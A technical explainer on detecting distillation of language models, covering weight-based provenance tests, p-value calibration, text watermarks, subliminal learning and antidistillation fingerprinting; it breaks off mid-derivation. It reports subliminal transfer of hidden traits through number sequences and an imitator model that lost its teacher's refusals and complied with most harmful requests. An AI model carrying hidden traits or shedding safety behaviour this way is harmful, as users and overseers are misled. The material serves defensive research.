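# Detecting whether a model was distilled from another when the student's architecture is unknown

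## What a test for distillation has to establish

Distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the outputs are mostly text. A developer sends the teacher many thousands of prompts and trains the student to write answers like the teacher's. Developers often distill their own models because a small student costs less to run. Distillation becomes a problem when the teacher belongs to a rival whose terms of use forbid it. The rival then has to determine, from whatever it can observe, whether a suspect model was distilled from its own.

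Detecting distillation became a pressing problem in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude through fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026).

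The suspect model itself may contain little evidence of distillation. A student can differ from its teacher in architecture (the type, number and width of its layers, and how they connect) and in tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes). It also usually shares none of the teacher's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

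To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The older form of distillation uses all of those probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in their work on image and speech recognisers. They pointed out that a network that recognises a picture of a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and that the ratio between the two carries information about how the network generalises. So they trained a small network on a large network's full set of probabilities. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with 67 for the large network. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, the student still recognised 98.6 percent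 of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term.

Hinton and colleagues wrote that it is better to think of a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs than as its parameter values, which is how people tend to see it. This matters for detection because a mapping can be transferred to a network with a different architecture.

At each position in a text, the teacher language model gives token v a probability q(v), and the student gives it p(v). Training on the teacher's probabilities lowers −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the whole vocabulary. If the developer sees only the token w that the teacher wrote, q becomes 1 for w and 0 for every other token, and the sum reduces to −log p(w). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the ordinary objective of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example texts. Distillation from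 text is therefore fine-tuning on examples written by another model.

Rivals nearly always have to train on the teacher's text. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution and a tokenizer common to both models, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest commercial models usually provide neither. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide for developers who reach Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the field for token probabilities ("logprobs") as always empty. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature, though someone in the same thread reports getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1. Neither page gives a reason, but a plausible one is that probabilities teach a student more per example than text alone, so providing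 them makes a model easier to imitate.

A student can learn a lot from the teacher's text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained students from two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts. When another model judged responses to held-out prompts, the best student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. That student had scored 50.0 before distillation, and a tester could hardly infer distillation from such a modest gain.

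A tester can hope to find a side effect of distillation. Text mixes a teacher's decisions (what to answer, which button to click) with its style and phrasing, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* puts it, and a student trained on the text learns both. The student's developer mostly wants the decisions, but much of the evidence for distillation is in the style and phrasing that the student learns along with them.

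### Copies keep their parent's weights, students do not

Well-developed methods can identify copied models by their weights. Fine-tuning an open model shifts its weights a little but leaves most of their structure in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an exact statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently doesn't change what the model computes. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, while the orders of two models trained from separate random weights should match only by chance. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the real order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma,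 had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

The same paper defines two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one later learned from the other's outputs, so distillation falls outside what it studies.

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool for tracing where a model came from, makes such comparisons. It first checks the declared architecture. If that is inconclusive, it computes five signals from the weights. One signal compares embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for each token. The tool measures the angle between every pair of vectors for a set of anchor tokens, then correlates these angles with the other model's. The angles depend on the particular training run, and fine-tuning barely changes them. Another signal directly compares samples of the weights, layer by layer,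 which should be almost uncorrelated in independently trained models. If two models have different numbers of layers, the tool drops the signals it cannot compute and uses the rest. It excludes tokenizer overlap from the verdict because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and it misclassified four. The failures involved either a vocabulary rebuilt from scratch or a distillation that cut a 12-layer model to 4 layers and halved its width. Cisco regards these as "fundamental limits of pairwise weight comparison" rather than faults in the software.

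A change of architecture is only part of what defeats these tools. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first aligns the hidden units of two models of different shapes, and used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike their first test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but it works on a new architecture as long as some of the old weights survive. In distillation from text, none need survive. If a Qwen2.5 student had learned from GPT-5-Chat, a weight comparison would correctly trace it to Qwen2.5 but would give no information about GPT-5-Chat, even if OpenAI compared the student with GPT-5-Chat's own weights. The tests also need downloadable weights, which are not available for a suspect model behind a commercial interface.

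A fingerprint is any feature, natural or planted, by which someone can recognise a model or its descendants. Fingerprints taken from behaviour do not require access to the weights, but most of them, like those taken from weights, are designed to find modified copies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a wide gap in reliability between fingerprints from weights and fingerprints from outputs when used for that purpose. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) judge existing fingerprinting methods largely ineffective for detecting distillation, because the methods were designed to recognise direct descent from a known base model.

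### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about a suspect model tend to run several questions together:

- Is the suspect a copy of the teacher, perhaps a modified one?
- Did its developer train it on text that the teacher wrote?
- Which of several possible teachers wrote that text?
- Was the use deliberate, and did anyone forbid it?

A "yes" to one of these questions settles little about the others. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA has disclosed that some Nemotron models start from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, that others start from its own weights or Meta's, and that it has also used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data. A Nemotron model can therefore have learned from Qwen's text without starting from Qwen's weights.

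Researchers disagree about whether a distilled student counts as related to its teacher. Zhu and colleagues call the student independent. Cisco's definition of what its kit is supposed to measure includes distillation as a form of descent. But Chang and colleagues, writing later for Cisco and a partner firm, explain that the definition covers only formal distillation, and that training on another model's synthetic text does not by itself count. Most distillation from a rival's interface is hard to classify under that distinction. A verdict of "related" or "independent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

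Naming the teacher is a different task from deciding whether there was one. For image classifiers and image generators, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks which model in a list of candidates taught a given student. The tester can answer by ranking the candidates, without setting a threshold, but this always produces a name, even when the true teacher is not on the list or the student had no teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two tasks separately for language models. It found that deciding whether there was a teacher is much harder than naming one, because a threshold tuned on one group of models did not work well on another.

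A trace of the teacher in a model's answers does not show that the developer intended to distil that teacher. A developer may train on a dataset that somebody else compiled from the teacher's answers, or on web pages where users have posted them, without holding an account with the teacher's owner. Or the developer may distil from a model that was itself a student. Each route could leave a trace of the original teacher. Moreover, Anthropic and the NSA, CISA and FBI all call distillation itself a legitimate technique. Their complaint concerns terms of use, evasion of regional restrictions and false accounts. Evidence on those matters comes from contracts and account records, not from a statistic computed from the suspect's answers.

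### What the tester has, and what stays hidden

How far a test can go depends on what the tester can get hold of.

| The tester has | What this makes possible | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the suspect | Looking for patterns in its answers to chosen prompts | Any suspect that the public can query |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how well the suspect predicts the teacher's text | Open-weight suspects and a few commercial interfaces |
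| Weights | Finding copies, and computing probabilities for any text | Open-weight suspects only |
| The teacher's logs | Testing on the very prompts a suspected customer sent | The teacher's owner only |
| An earlier version of the suspect | Measuring what changed between two releases | Model families with a suitable older release |

Papers call several of these situations "black-box". Huang and colleagues count access to token probabilities as black-box, and Rawat and colleagues in effect do the same, because their method needs those probabilities. In the stricter sense, the tester sees only the text the suspect returns. That sense fits a closed commercial rival better, and a result obtained with token probabilities may not hold there.

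The large companies' own defences rely on logs. According to Rawat and colleagues, these defences examine request metadata and links between network addresses. A company can use such records to find out who asked what and how often, but not to prove that the customer then trained a model on the answers, and an outside auditor does not have them. Logs do help with a model-based test, though. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a short preliminary study, assumes that the teacher's owner has found the suspect's queries in its logs and can test the suspect on exactly those queries.

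The tester may not know the student's size, model family, tokenizer or training recipe, or which prompts its developer sent to the teacher, and each gap makes distillation harder to detect. If the tokenizers differ, the two models split the same sentence at different places, so their token probabilities no longer line up one to one. The signal may also be weaker if the teacher and student come from different families. Chen and Du could separate distilled models from those not distilled from the teacher more clearly when teacher and student were both Qwen models than when a Llama model was distilled from Qwen. The prompts matter because, as Huang and colleagues argue, a student shows its teacher's patterns most strongly on the kind of task it was distilled for and less reliably elsewhere.

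The training recipe is perhaps the least appreciated of these. Chi and colleagues compared two students of GPT-5-Chat that began as the same Qwen model. One was simply fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. The other was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The simply fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat, but the other student got better scores. A test that counts shared phrases would therefore find more evidence of distillation in the student that imitated the teacher less well.

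### How sure is sure enough

Chen and Du's small study shows how a tester can turn a score into a statement about confidence. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every suspect started from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du trained 50 innocent shadow models from the same Llama model, using reference answers to a set of questions and none of the teacher's text. (Shadow models are models that a tester trains to learn how innocent or distilled models behave.) They then scored each model on how well it predicted the teacher's written reasoning, summed over 500 questions.

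If k of the 50 innocent models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is (1 + k) / (50 + 1). It estimates how often a model with no link to the teacher would produce a result at least as strong as the suspect's. If four innocent models score at least as high, p is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence. If none does, p is 1/51, or about 0.02, the minimum possible with 50 innocent models, however extreme the suspect's score. With only five innocent models, the minimum would be 1/6. To reach 0.001, the tester would have to train 999.

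A p-value applies to a single suspect model, while the false-positive rate and the detection rate describe the test as a whole. The false-positive rate is the share of non-distilled models that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of distilled models that it flags. The detection rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate, because a test that flags every model also flags every distilled one. Chen and Du report a detection rate of 100 percent at a false-positive rate of about 2 percent.

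A false-positive rate of 2 percent is too high for an accusation. Suppose a company screens 1,000 released models, of which 10 are its students. A test that catches every student and has a 2 percent false-positive rate would flag all 10, along with about 20 of the 990 innocent models, so two accusations in three would be false. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the company could screen all 1,000 models and most likely accuse nobody wrongly. The chance that a flagged model is a student depends on how common students are among the models tested, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 98 percent chance of guilt.

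False positives and false negatives also have different consequences. Cisco tells users of its definition to label a pair independent whenever the evidence is ambiguous. It reasons that a false positive leads directly to a licensing accusation or an intellectual-property claim, while later reviews and audits may still catch a missed case.

Even with more computing power, a p-value only rules out the kinds of innocent model that the comparison set represents. Chen and Du's innocent models shared the suspect's starting point and training procedure, and the experimenters knew that the fine-tuning data contained none of the teacher's text. A real suspect's training procedure is unknown, and its training data includes years of web text. It might outscore all 50 comparison models even if its developer never queried the teacher. Chen and Du list the assumption of a shared training procedure as a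 limitation.

### Marking the teacher beforehand, or not

One family of tests avoids this problem by watermarking the teacher's text in advance. The watermark is a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key, and the owner later looks for it in the suspect. This makes innocence easier to define, because a model not trained on the marked text should not favour one key over another. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. It chooses the teacher's tokens to leave the strongest trace in a student of unknown architecture, using another model as a stand-in for the student. The paper criticises earlier watermarks because a trace strong enough to survive in the student often required a considerable loss of quality in the teacher's answers. Watermarking also cannot detect distillation from text that the teacher produced before its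 owner introduced the watermark.

The other family of tests looks for evidence that distillation leaves without any change to the teacher. *Watermark Basins* (2026) traces one line of this work to "dataset inference", a 2021 method that tests whether a suspect shares private knowledge of the victim's training data. The method's inventors doubted marks because an inserted mark lies outside a model's normal behaviour, so a thief's copy does not always preserve it. Tests without a mark do not affect the teacher's customers, and an owner can apply them to models that already exist. But the tester needs another baseline for innocence, which can come from shadow models, an earlier version of the suspect, or a list of rival teachers.

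## Theory: why a mark in the teacher's text can reach any student

A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and it picks among them at random. A text watermark uses a secret key to bias these picks too slightly for a reader to notice.

Work on tracing data into trained models began with images. In 2020 Sablayrolles and colleagues made imperceptible changes to training images and found a statistical trace in classifiers trained on them. They called such data radioactive. Their test gave a calibrated p-value even when only 1 percent of the images carried the mark, according to the summary in *Watermark Basins*. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that watermarked text also leaves a statistical trace in models trained on it.

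### From a key to a green list

The best-known text watermark is a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the teacher writes each token, its software feeds the key and the last few tokens, called the window, into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share γ (gamma) of all tokens, often a quarter or a half. Window sizes below count only the preceding tokens, so with a window of one, the previous token is the only token that affects the split.

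Suppose the text so far ends in "the weather is" and the window is one token. The key and the token "is" might select a green list that contains "cold" and "fine" but not "warm" or "bad". The same list applies after every "is" in every answer, while an unrelated list applies after "was".

The software then adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling, so the constant multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ. If the green tokens had a total probability of L before, they now have

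L·e^δ / (L·e^δ + 1 − L).

With L = 0.5 and δ = 2, the green share rises from 50 to 88 percent. The bias has little effect when the next word is almost certain. For example, if a red token has a probability of 99.9 percent, the same δ raises the green share from 0.1 to only 0.7 percent. The mark therefore appears mostly where several next words are plausible, and much less in fixed phrases and routine calculations.

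This is a biasing watermark, because it changes the probabilities themselves, which lowers the quality of the text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the perplexity of text from Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Unmarked text had a perplexity of 11.8. With a window of one, marked text had a perplexity of 12.7 at δ = 1 and 16.5 at δ = 2.

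### Changing only the source of randomness

Averaged over all possible keys, a distortion-free watermark leaves each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The key only replaces the random numbers that the software would otherwise use to pick a token.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the oldest such scheme, Gumbel-max. The key and the window determine a pseudo-random number R_v between 0 and 1 for every token v in the vocabulary. The software then writes the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability the model gives token v.

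*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) equivalently describes the choice of token as a race. Each token v covers a distance of −ln R_v at speed p_v, and the software writes the first token to finish. Suppose the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.7 and "cold" 0.3, and the key produces the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. "Fine" takes 0.69/0.7 = 0.99 units of time and "cold" takes 0.105/0.3 = 0.35, so the software writes "cold". The distances vary from key to key and follow an exponential distribution, which means each token's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. Over all keys, "cold" therefore wins 30 percent of the time, exactly as it would without a watermark.

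The key's owner can recompute the values of R later. The chosen tokens tend to have high values, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. This sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. The excess grows with the text's entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token was at each step.

Google's SynthID achieves the same property with a tournament. It samples candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and eliminates them over several rounds, using numbers that depend on the key to decide each match. Because every candidate comes from the model's distribution and none has an advantage when averaged over keys, the winner follows that distribution too. SynthID runs in Gemini, and OpenAI uses a distortion-free scheme called textGrain. *Watermark Basins* also includes the marking of Claude's text in this category.

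A "distortion-free" watermark leaves the teacher's distribution unchanged only on average over keys, and a teacher normally writes with one key or a few. Under a fixed key, the text after a given window leans towards the same high-numbered tokens each time, and this lean is the signal a student can learn. It can also be noticeable in the teacher's answers. Plain Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a window that recurs within an answer can make the text loop. In the Gu experiments, 34 percent of three-token sequences were repeats under Gumbel-max with a window of two, compared with 3 percent in unmarked text. Widening the window to four reduced this to 9 percent.

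SynthID and the TextSeal schemes restore variety by mixing in fresh randomness, which weakens the mark. The *TextSeal2* paper proves that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the choice of token. An owner who wants a strong mark therefore gives up some fluency with a biasing scheme, or some variety of answers with a distortion-free one.

### What the training loss contains

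Fine-tuning on the teacher's text lowers −log p(w) for each token w in it. Suppose a window recurs often in the training data and the marked text continues it with token v in a fraction q*(v) of cases. The student's average loss at that window is −Σ q*(v) log p(v), if we ignore the words before the window. This loss is smallest when p equals q*. Its slope with respect to the student's score for token v is p(v) − q*(v), so training raises the score of any token that the student predicts too rarely. At first, these tokens will include many green ones.

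Neither expression refers to layers, widths or starting weights, so any model that learns from text by this loss is pushed towards the watermark, whatever its architecture. Gu and colleagues point out that the student doesn't need the teacher's tokenizer either.

The argument establishes which way the student moves but not how far. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) states the general rule that the more closely a model fits the marked text, the more of the token-level bias it memorises. Sander and colleagues had measured this on students built from the first Llama model and fine-tuned on 100,000 instructions and answers from a marked Llama 2 teacher. With 10,000 scored predictions, the typical p-value was about 10^−32. A tenfold higher learning rate lowered it to 10^−58, while a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters raised it to 10^−11.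 A student with 13 billion parameters gave almost the same result as one with 7 billion, so the training recipe mattered much more than the model's size in these tests. Xu and colleagues' antidistillation fingerprinting builds on the same dependence.

### Windows the student has seen

A hash function makes the green lists of different windows unrelated. What a student learns about the list that follows "is" doesn't help it with the list that follows "was". The student can favour green tokens only after windows that occurred in its marked training text, which is why window size matters so much.

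Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible windows of one token, about a billion of two and about 10^18 of four. The instruction data in the Sander experiments contained 14 million tokens. That is enough to show a student the common one-token windows thousands of times, but most four-token windows never occur, and most of the rest occur only once. Wide windows therefore weaken the trace in two ways. The student memorises less because the same window and continuation seldom repeat in training, and the tester finds fewer windows that the student has learned anything about.

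A wider window makes the mark much harder to detect in the student. For students trained entirely on marked continuations of Wikipedia articles, the typical p-value with 30,000 scored tokens was about 10^−44 for a window of one, 10^−10 for a window of two and only 0.04 for a window of four. In the teacher's own text, the mark was about equally easy to detect with windows of two and four. A company could therefore deploy a watermark that identifies its text well but does not help it detect distillation.

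Ordinary answers from a suspect contain few useful windows, so Sander and colleagues target the contexts in which the teacher's marks arose. If the suspect's weights are public, the tester feeds it marked text from the teacher and scores the suspect's predicted token at each position. If the suspect returns only text, the tester sends it prompts from the teacher's data and counts only windows that occur in the teacher's marked output. In one test of the text-only case, 1 percent of the training data carried the mark and the tester had that data. After 75,000 scored tokens, the p-value was 10^−12 with this filter and 10^−8 without it.

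The tester also has to guess the subject matter. For students trained on marked English text, the test gave p-values below 10^−50 when they wrote in English. When they wrote in other languages, where few windows overlap, the p-values ranged from about 10^−8 to 10^−2.

### The green-share test

The simplest test checks whether the suspect gives green tokens more probability than expected by chance. The version in the Xu paper starts from n contexts, each ending in a different window. For each context, the tester computes the green list and records the total probability the suspect gives it. If the suspect returns only text, the tester samples one token and records 1 for green or 0 for red. The average of the n values is the green share, g.

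The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output is independent of the key. For an independent suspect, each green list is a random selection of a fraction γ of the vocabulary. Every token has a chance γ of being on it, so the expected green probability is Σ γ·p(v) = γ, whatever the suspect's probabilities are. Because the windows differ, the n lists are independent of each other. The green share is then an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays: the chance that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With t = g − γ this gives the p-value

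p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

For γ = 0.5, the numbers come out as follows.

| Distinct contexts (n) | Green share (g) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.0003 |
| 40,000 | 0.51 | 0.0003 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.0003 |

The number of contexts needed for a given confidence is inversely proportional to the square of the excess over γ. A trace half as strong needs four times as many contexts, and one a tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many. This explains why Sander and colleagues score hundreds of thousands of tokens, although about a hundred are enough to recognise marked text.

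Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. When the values are all 0 or 1, the tester can instead use the exact binomial distribution, as Sander and colleagues do, which would change the result in the first row of the table from 0.14 to about 0.02. But the inequality also covers values between 0 and 1, which arise when the tester reads probabilities from open weights. Xu and colleagues checked the bound on 100 students fine-tuned on unmarked text. At every threshold, the share of students wrongly flagged was no larger than the p-value.

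The proof holds only under certain conditions, which a careless test can violate. With a window of zero, the same green list applies at every position. Students learn this variant most easily, but the tester then has effectively one context, however many tokens are scored. A model that was not distilled from the teacher could therefore produce green tokens at a rate above γ just because some very common words happen to be green.

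If the tester's prompts contain marked text, a suspect model that was never trained on marked text may still repeat phrases from the prompt, including their green tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of window and token only once and skip any window that already appeared in the prompt. When they dropped the second rule in the closed-model test, models never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10^−30, which would wrongly count as overwhelming evidence that they had been. With both rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

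### Ranking the key against decoys

*Watermark Basins* uses a test that needs no formula for how the score behaves. The tester draws M decoy keys from the same random generator that produced the real one and computes the suspect's score under each. The p-value then has the same form as Chen and Du's, with decoy keys in place of innocent models:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (M + 1).

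If the suspect's text carries no information about the real key, that key is indistinguishable from the decoys and equally likely to have any rank. As before, the number of comparisons limits how small the p-value can be, and here the minimum is 1/(M + 1).

Decoy keys allow a fair comparison without innocent models that resemble the suspect, because the same suspect is scored under every key. Any oddity in its training or vocabulary affects the scores of the real key and the decoys alike. This also solves the problem of a fixed green list, since a tendency to use common words will raise some decoys' scores as much as the real key's. Decoys can take far less computation than innocent models. For the green-share score, a new key only requires recomputing the lists for text already in hand. The guarantee holds only if the owner drew the real key at random and the test prompts contain no text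 marked with that key.

### When the tokenizers differ

Green lists and windows consist of the teacher's tokens. If the teacher splits "watermarking" into "water" and "marking" while the student splits it into "watermark" and "ing", the student never makes the choice that the teacher's green list influenced. It has to learn the pattern as a tendency of some strings to follow others, spread across its own tokens.

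If the suspect returns text, the tester only has to re-tokenize it with the teacher's tokenizer and score it as usual. For probabilities read from an open model, Xu and colleagues tokenize each test passage with both the teacher's and the suspect's tokenizers, keep only the positions where both place a token boundary, and then remove contexts that end in the same window. This discards some positions, so the tester needs more text to reach the same n.

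Gu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on whether the mark survives. They had Llama 2 7B write 640,000 marked passages and trained two students on them. One was another copy of Llama 2 7B, and the other was Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model with a different tokenizer. They then used Llama 2's tokenizer to compute the typical p-value of a single 200-token passage from each student.

| Watermark | Llama 2 student | Pythia student |
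|---|---|---|
| Green list, window 0, δ = 2 | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−17 |
| Green list, window 1, δ = 2 | 8 × 10^−7 | 4 × 10^−6 |
| Green list, window 1, δ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Green list, window 2, δ = 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, window 2 | 3 × 10^−17 | 3 × 10^−14 |
| Gumbel-max, window 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Changing the tokenizer weakened detection only a little. The strength of the bias and the width of the window mattered far more, and they affected both students in the same way. However, every passage in the training data carried the mark, which made detection easier. The experiment also changed the student's size along with its tokenizer, so it can't separate the two effects. Both vocabularies were built for mostly English text, and tokenizers that divide words very differently might weaken detection more.

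### Subliminal learning, a trace without a key

A teacher's text can also carry hidden patterns that nobody planted. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own. The researchers called this subliminal learning. If it worked between any two models, it could be used to detect distillation without a watermark.

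The original theory suggested that a mark in the teacher's text would reach only students that share the teacher's starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the theorem behind it, which says that under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. Cloud and colleagues also found that number sequences mostly failed to pass traits between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this failure by tracing the effect to a direction in the teacher's internal activations, parts of which are specific to that model and mean little in another. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile even within one model. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning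 method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

In newer experiments, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when training all the weights, contrary to Nief and colleagues, and also between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Transfer between different models was much weaker, however. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did, and the median rise among these was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures but similar tokenizers, 14 percent of students did so, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

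*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger chat models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

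For a tester who doesn't know the student's architecture, a shift of a few points in the student's preference for cats may be useless as evidence even if it is real, because nobody can say how often an unrelated model would come to prefer cats. A watermark is better evidence because its pattern is put in the text by design and doesn't depend on the two models having similar internals. Its key is also random, so the tester can estimate how often an unrelated model would match it by chance.

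### No guarantee of detection, no proof of intent

The formulas above limit false accusations, but they don't guarantee that a test will catch a real student. That depends on factors the owner doesn't control, including the share of marked text in the training data, how closely the student fits it, how many windows the tester hits, and what the developer does afterwards. Sander and colleagues took students whose fine-tuning data was 10 percent marked and trained them again on text written by people, which weakened the typical p-value from 10^−15 to 10^−8. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermark from their students' generations. Both results can hold because a trace too faint to detect in a single passage can still show up when a tester pools many thousands of predictions. But when a test finds nothing, there is no theorem for calculating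 how much distillation it would have missed.

A very small p-value rules out chance, so something must connect the suspect's text to the key. *Watermark Basins* argues that the only possible connection is that the teacher's marked text entered the suspect's training. But this does not prove that the developer chose that text. Sander and colleagues mention paid annotators who use a chatbot to do their work, so that a developer who ordered human-written data receives a model's text without knowing it.

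Text with the teacher's watermark can come from another model. Gu and colleagues trained an imitator on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test set. The imitator complied with 71 percent of those requests, and its harmful answers carried Llama 2-Chat's watermark with a typical p-value of 0.002. They conclude that a watermark can show that a machine wrote a text, but that nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

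## Controlled experiments: what a detectable fingerprint costs in answer quality

A stronger green-list watermark is easier to find in students, but it can make the teacher's answers less accurate as well as less fluent. Antidistillation fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues first released in February 2026, is designed to leave a larger trace in the student for the same damage to the teacher's answers. It keeps the green lists and the green-share test and changes only how strongly the teacher's software favours each green token.

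### A method first built to spoil the text

The idea comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method by several of the same researchers. It had a different aim, which was to make the teacher's written reasoning bad training data while the teacher still answered correctly.

In both methods, the owner picks a proxy model as a stand-in for the unknown student and works out how training on each possible next token would change it. Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token t. One small training step on t moves the proxy's weights a distance η (eta) in the direction that raises log q_t. If L is any quantity that depends on the weights, the step changes it by approximately

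η · ⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩.

The brackets stand for an inner product, Δ_t, which is positive when the step that teaches token t also raises L. The software adds λ·Δ_t to the teacher's score for token t before drawing the next token, so λ (lambda) sets the strength of the effect.

In antidistillation sampling, L is the proxy's error on a set of test problems, and the teacher is more likely to choose tokens that would make a student worse at those problems. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues compute the gradient of L once, make a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted slightly along that gradient, and compare the two copies' probabilities for each token. This takes two passes through the proxy for every token the teacher generates.

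Raising the temperature makes the teacher's choices more random and also spoils the text. To push a student's maths accuracy below its level before distillation, the experimenters had to raise the temperature until the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student with the teacher at 70 percent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) estimates that, at settings where the teacher keeps at least 70 percent accuracy, a 20 percent loss for the teacher comes with a loss of about 40 percent for the student.

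The damage to the teacher's answers can be obvious. In one published example, from a setting with about 71 percent accuracy, the answer to a question about a painter's sales begins with the word "fiber" repeated many times, followed by an apology that its main role is to provide "XML-RPC requests" and then a correct solution. The damage to the student may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail once the developer trains the student further by rewarding good answers.

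Even when antidistillation sampling works, it gives the teacher's owner no evidence of distillation, because a student can be weak for many reasons. A fingerprint should leave a trace that the owner can test for, while letting the student learn normally so that its developer has no reason to discard the data.

### From the gradient to a usable formula

Xu and colleagues keep the inner product and change L. It becomes the total probability that the proxy gives to the green list S at the current position:

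L = Σ q_t, summed over the tokens in S.

The teacher is now more likely to choose tokens that would make a student trained on them produce more green-list tokens. But the green list and the gradient of L both change at every position, so the gradient can't be computed just once.

They therefore derive a formula that needs no gradients. Let z_i be the proxy's score for token i. Differentiating L with respect to this score gives

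r_i = q_i · (I[i ∈ S] − L),

where I[i ∈ S] is 1 if token i is green and 0 if it is red. Raising the score of a green token raises L, and raising the score of a red one lowers it. In both cases the effect is proportional to the token's probability.

Training changes weights, though, and the scores change only as a result. Let K be a matrix with one row and one column per token, whose entry K_ij is the inner product of the gradients of z_i and z_j. It measures how far a training step that raises the score of token i also moves the score of token j. The chain rule then gives

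Δ_t = (e_t − q)ᵀ K r,

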